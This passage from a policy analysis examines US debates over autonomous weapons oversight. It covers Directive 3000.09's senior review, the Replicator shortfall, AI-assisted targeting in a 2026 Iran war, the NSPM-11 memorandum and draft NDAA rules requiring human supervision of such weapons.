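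ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) makes more specific proposals, including a minimum time requirement that would make semi-autonomous operation the default and full autonomy an exception for particular missions. Before winning a contract, companies would also have to document an AI system's known failure modes and show that it met standards for robustness and oversight. The reasoning is that once the military fields a system, its design largely determines how well people can oversee it. These rules would be easier to check than a general duty to use judgment, but a fixed minimum time could endanger a ship under missile attack unless the law made an exception.

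Neither Horowitz nor the department seems to have replied publicly to McManus. Horowitz's own argument gives her some support, because if the directive mostly repeats requirements that every weapon must meet, putting them into law should add little burden. A defender of the directive could answer that the Pentagon can correct its own policy, as it did in 2023, more easily than Congress can amend a law.

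### The case for more speed

In May 2022 other Pentagon officials, including Mike Brown and Heidi Shyu, were calling for faster adoption without Horowitz's emphasis on responsibility. Brown and Shyu were discussing how the Pentagon buys technology, not attacking the rules on autonomous weapons. Both had spoken before Horowitz gave his "responsible speed" speech, so they were not answering him, although Breaking Defense's coverage of the speech alongside their remarks can make the three sound like participants in one debate.

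Brown, a former chief executive of the cybersecurity company Symantec, ran the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military. In a 2022 Breaking Defense interview, *Outgoing DIU head ‘frustrated… we’re not supported’ more by big Pentagon*, he proposed rewarding programme managers for speed rather than for compliance and risk avoidance. He accepted that more projects would fail, but thought the department could treat the failures as experiments and learn from them. He also wanted small centres that would quickly adopt new commercial products, such as satellite imagery, small drones and wearable devices.

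In C4ISRNET's *Pentagon must rethink incentives, outgoing DIU chief says* (2022), Brown explained that a manager who tries commercial technology and fails will probably suffer for it, while one who succeeds and saves money may only end up with a smaller budget, because the savings go back to the Treasury. He suggested letting programmes keep some of what they save.

According to Brown, the department takes an average of nine to 26 years to bring in a new capability, while his unit, DIU, took one or two. DIU had an advantage in this comparison because it was buying technology that companies had already largely developed. The comparison still shows how much time the Pentagon could save when a suitable product exists. In response to Brown's complaints about weak support, a Pentagon spokesman said that Hicks appreciated DIU's work. The spokesman did not address Brown's proposal on incentives.

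Five days before Horowitz's speech, Shyu, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a House subcommittee that failure should be expected in early science and technology work, according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2023). She contrasted this work with programmes of record, formal purchasing programmes with set budgets and schedules, where a failure can end a manager's career. She said the Pentagon had to "change the entire mentality" if it wanted to fail fast and accelerate. Breaking Defense instead reported her as saying that failure should "absolutely" be expected in programmes of record.

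Under her plan for faster progress, the military would test prototypes in realistic battlefield conditions, let engineers fix the ones that failed, and test them again six months later. Directive 3000.09 does not restrict this early work, so her tolerance for failed prototypes is compatible with Horowitz's approach. Shyu also blamed the budget process. Officials may have to request money two or three years before they can buy a product, and she said the product is obsolete by then.

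Brown's proposal could conflict with responsible speed if the Pentagon applied it to autonomous weapons, which Brown did not suggest. A manager whose promotion depended on speed would have a reason to argue that a weapon was exempt from senior review. The department could avoid this conflict by rewarding managers for faster contracts while leaving safety decisions to people whose careers do not depend on the schedule. Horowitz does not seem to have replied to either official.

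### Where the sides disagree

Brown and Shyu's complaints about purchasing leave the main dispute between Horowitz and the advocates of firmer limits, which turns on four points:

- **Whether internal review restrains anything.** Horowitz says an unlawful or unreliable weapon would fail. Critics see a process that officials can waive and outsiders cannot inspect.
- **Whether military self-interest produces enough safety.** Horowitz relies on commanders' need for weapons that work. Critics point to bystanders, commercial pressure and past technologies that failed despite high hopes.
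- **Whether example spreads norms.** Horowitz expects other countries to learn from published American rules. Critics expect them to copy the weapons, with or without the rules.
- **Whether a policy without a statute lasts.** Horowitz accepts that a president can replace the directive but says the underlying legal duties would remain. Critics want Congress to protect the additional safeguards as well.

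## What the record shows on the disputed points

### Review and speed

Replicator is the closest thing to a public test of whether the Pentagon could field autonomous systems quickly under Directive 3000.09. Hicks announced it in August 2023 with a goal of fielding thousands of systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), published three months after the announcement, described immense technological and personnel challenges.

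The Pentagon missed the goal. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the military had received hundreds of systems instead of thousands. The newspaper said that some systems were unreliable, that others cost too much or took too long to build in quantity, and that officials struggled to find software that could command drones from different manufacturers together. It did not list senior review as a reason. The shortfall therefore fits Horowitz's older argument about adoption capacity better than it fits the idea that safety rules hold the military back.

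Replicator is weaker evidence about the review, because many of its systems probably never needed one. The Switchblade 600, one of the first purchases the Pentagon named, is a small flying munition whose operator chooses the target, which would normally make it semi-autonomous. The Pentagon kept other parts of the list of Replicator systems secret.

There seems to be no public evidence that senior review has ever delayed, changed or stopped a particular weapon. The Pentagon declined to comment on individual systems when DefenseScoop (2023) asked in September, and Horowitz had given the outlet a similar answer that summer.

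Some members of Congress may know more, because a law passed for fiscal year 2025 already requires the Pentagon to report to them on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In June 2026, Representative Ilhan Omar proposed adding to those reports an assessment of whether the Pentagon's review and use of these weapons keeps human commanders responsible (Omar 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-33*).

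Exemptions and waivers may account for some of the public silence, and the reviewers may approve everything else. Managers may also drop or redesign a weapon early to avoid the review, so the review could restrain the Pentagon without leaving any record of a refusal. The Pentagon could narrow down these explanations without naming any weapon by publishing how many requests it received, how many it approved or waived, and how long each took. Until it does, there is little evidence for either Horowitz's confidence in the review or the critics' suspicion of it.

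### Safety in practice

Horowitz expects the military to test carefully because it needs weapons that work. But the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 would cut by two-thirds the budget of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees trials under realistic combat conditions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

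This is only a request, and Congress decides how much the office gets. The armed services run most weapons tests, so testing would continue with a smaller office. But fewer people independent of the service buying the weapon would check the results. A department that cared most about reliable weapons would probably protect those people's jobs, especially while buying AI faster.

Testing a weapon is also different from checking each target. On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing said that human approval might not be enough to keep people in control, because AI was doing more to identify targets and leaving less time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that the concern went beyond weapons that choose their own targets.

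The hearing was probably the one described in the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The commission is a House body that holds hearings but cannot write legislation. The witnesses at the hearing came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and two smaller research institutes. Their warning resembles Horowitz's worry about automation bias in headquarters. To measure the problem, researchers would need to know how long officers spend on each target and how often they reject the software's suggestions, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published either figure.

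The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced the most serious allegations, though some facts are settled. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using advanced AI to process large amounts of data. In remarks carried by Newswav, he said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that the tools could reduce work that once took hours or days to seconds. The two statements are compatible, but the speed is why the witnesses were worried about the human role, since a person can make every final decision and still have too little time to notice a mistake.

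Congress has had trouble checking the admiral's assurance. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not have enough detail to know whether a person was always involved in approving strikes, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*. He added that he was not looking for that detail.

The worst known case is the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. Iranian officials said it killed about 175 people, most of them children. The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and that the strike was a targeting mistake. Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth whether the Maven Smart System, the military's AI-assisted targeting software, had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, Common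 Dreams reported. It is not yet publicly known whether either happened, or whether AI contributed to the mistake at all. Eighty days after the strike, Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said the United States had still not taken responsibility.

AI's involvement is better established in another case. Newswav's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* described an investigation by The Independent and the monitoring group Airwars, which identified Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi as the first known civilian killed in an American airstrike acknowledged to have been AI-assisted. This does not show that the AI made an error, because the software may have helped find a legitimate target near him, or people may have made the fatal mistake at a later step.

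None of these strikes is known to have involved an autonomous weapon. Senior review does not cover a missile fired at a target that software recommended and an officer selected. Proof that AI misidentified the school would therefore show that one of the most dangerous uses of military AI falls outside the review, not that the review had failed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system.

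The House bill with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican is more direct. It would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios. That could catch errors an officer would miss by checking the same screen again. It would also take up some of the time the software saves, a serious drawback in a fast-moving battle. This is the clearest example so far of a conflict between speed and safety.

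In November 2026, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn's *Questions for Congress* was still setting out what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

### Norms by example

The Political Declaration was the main attempt to spread American practice abroad. The State Department launched it in February 2023 and issued a revised text that November. It covers all military AI, including software that supports decisions, so its scope is wider than that of Directive 3000.09. The states that endorse it agree that they should:

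- review military AI for compliance with the law of war;
- have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses, including weapons;
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it rigorously throughout its life;
- train the people who use it to understand its limits and avoid automation bias;
- reduce unintended bias and keep the design open to audit by their own experts;
- build in safeguards, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

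The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised text dropped that commitment.

By January 2024, 51 states including the United States had endorsed the declaration. Several more joined later that year, but Russia and China did not. That is a large number for a document less than a year old, and it supports Horowitz's view that many governments can accept rules about testing and good management. But endorsement doesn't show that a government follows the rules, and the declaration has no inspections or penalties. An ally might sign to please Washington or because it already had similar rules. A military that postponed a weapon or rewrote its procedures after endorsing the declaration would be stronger evidence of compliance.

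The declaration's present status is uncertain. The United States does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement, but it no longer acts as if it is trying to recruit other countries. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at a February 2026 summit on military AI in Spain endorsed a new set of voluntary principles. The United States, which had supported the statements from the two earlier summits in the series, did not endorse them, and neither did China. That weakens the example Horowitz was counting on, even if the documents stay online.

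Rivals' weapons programs can also influence American policy, and some American leaders give them more weight than anything published. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes leaders who think the country may have to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do.

The UN talks that Horowitz doubted have moved forward. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at an arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, November 2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

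The decision is less than the treaty that Human Rights Watch wanted, but it includes Russia, which the Political Declaration never did, and its timetable is much shorter than the one in the American proposal. The conference works by consensus, so the decision passed only because neither Washington nor Moscow objected, and either could still block the finished text.

The American example probably didn't drive the decision, since the United States had argued for something slower and weaker. But the experts will need workable language on testing, human judgment and legal review, and the directive and the declaration are obvious places to find it. If their wording appears in the text, Horowitz will have a better case that published rules spread. Nobody has yet shown that a rival has changed how it builds or uses weapons because of such rules.

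### Durability

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which orders national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It replaces a memorandum by President Biden that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". Agencies must quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies and ensure that nobody can, without approval, disable or modify a system the military relies on. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of the company's models, the memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use of their AI.

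Much of the language about safety survived the change of president. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* quoted a promise to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" while keeping rigorous oversight and testing. This promise is close to responsible speed, though there is no sign that the drafters took the idea from Horowitz. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for how their forces use AI.

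Horowitz helped write the Biden policies, yet he found "more continuity than change" in their replacement (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). He welcomed the emphasis on human accountability and thought updating Directive 3000.09 made sense because the technology had changed.

He objected to a "central credibility problem", the gap between what the memorandum said and what people believed the administration would do. He argued that accountability depends on officials who respect institutional checks, and that the White House had spent 18 months showing that it believed executive power had no constraints. He wanted Congress to keep paying close attention to the subject in that year's defense bill.

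This goes further than his earlier answer to critics, which was that separate rules on the use of force would keep people responsible if the directive disappeared. Those rules also work only if officials follow them. Funding for test oversight shows how far practice could depart from written policy. The administration's memorandum promises rigorous testing, but the administration also asked Congress to cut most of the money for the Pentagon office that independently oversees it.

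NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until about 3 September 2026, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told Breaking Defense that three months was enough for modest changes but that a sweeping overhaul would be hard to do properly in that time. He said he was "all for speed", but that speed without proper testing was "a catastrophe waiting to happen". A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite for American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce those risks if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise human judgment.

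By early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the Pentagon did not seem to have published a new directive. It may have missed the deadline or finished a version that it has not released. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say whether the senior review, its exemptions or the testing requirements will remain.

The memorandum also requires a yearly review of the directive, which CSIS describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Yearly reviews would let officials correct outdated definitions sooner than the old ten-year limit required. They would also give each defense secretary a regular occasion to loosen the directive, which may make it a less dependable restraint.

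The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to put the review process into law. It finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The provisions on autonomous weapons came mostly from a bill by two senior Democrats, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them into the main text. According to the Arms Control Association, the systems would have to:

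- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or end an attack;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control;
- give operators enough data to monitor them;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence, at least to people allowed to read it. The testing office would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The committee would thus be giving new duties to an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut.

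Parts of the draft law look stricter than the 2023 directive. The directive can permit a weapon that nobody can stop after launch if it passes senior review. The draft would require that operators be able to supervise and intervene. That would be hard to do with a drone designed to find its own target after jamming cuts its radio link. Lawmakers might accept a time limit or an automatic abort instead. If they don't, the law could rule out one of the main military uses of autonomy.

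The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and AI and would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, so the committee was not trying to slow the military down overall. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth has since started setting up his own Autonomous Warfare Command. The draft would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not for choosing nuclear targets.

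The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), and the two chambers have to agree on a single text before the president can sign it. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has described the bill as "almost done" in an undated review of its own recommendations. On 3 December, however, lawmakers were still considering whether to add stricter controls on AI chip exports, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). It is not yet clear whether the final bill will include the Senate's provisions on autonomous weapons. Without them, Hegseth could remove the senior review when he reissues the directive.
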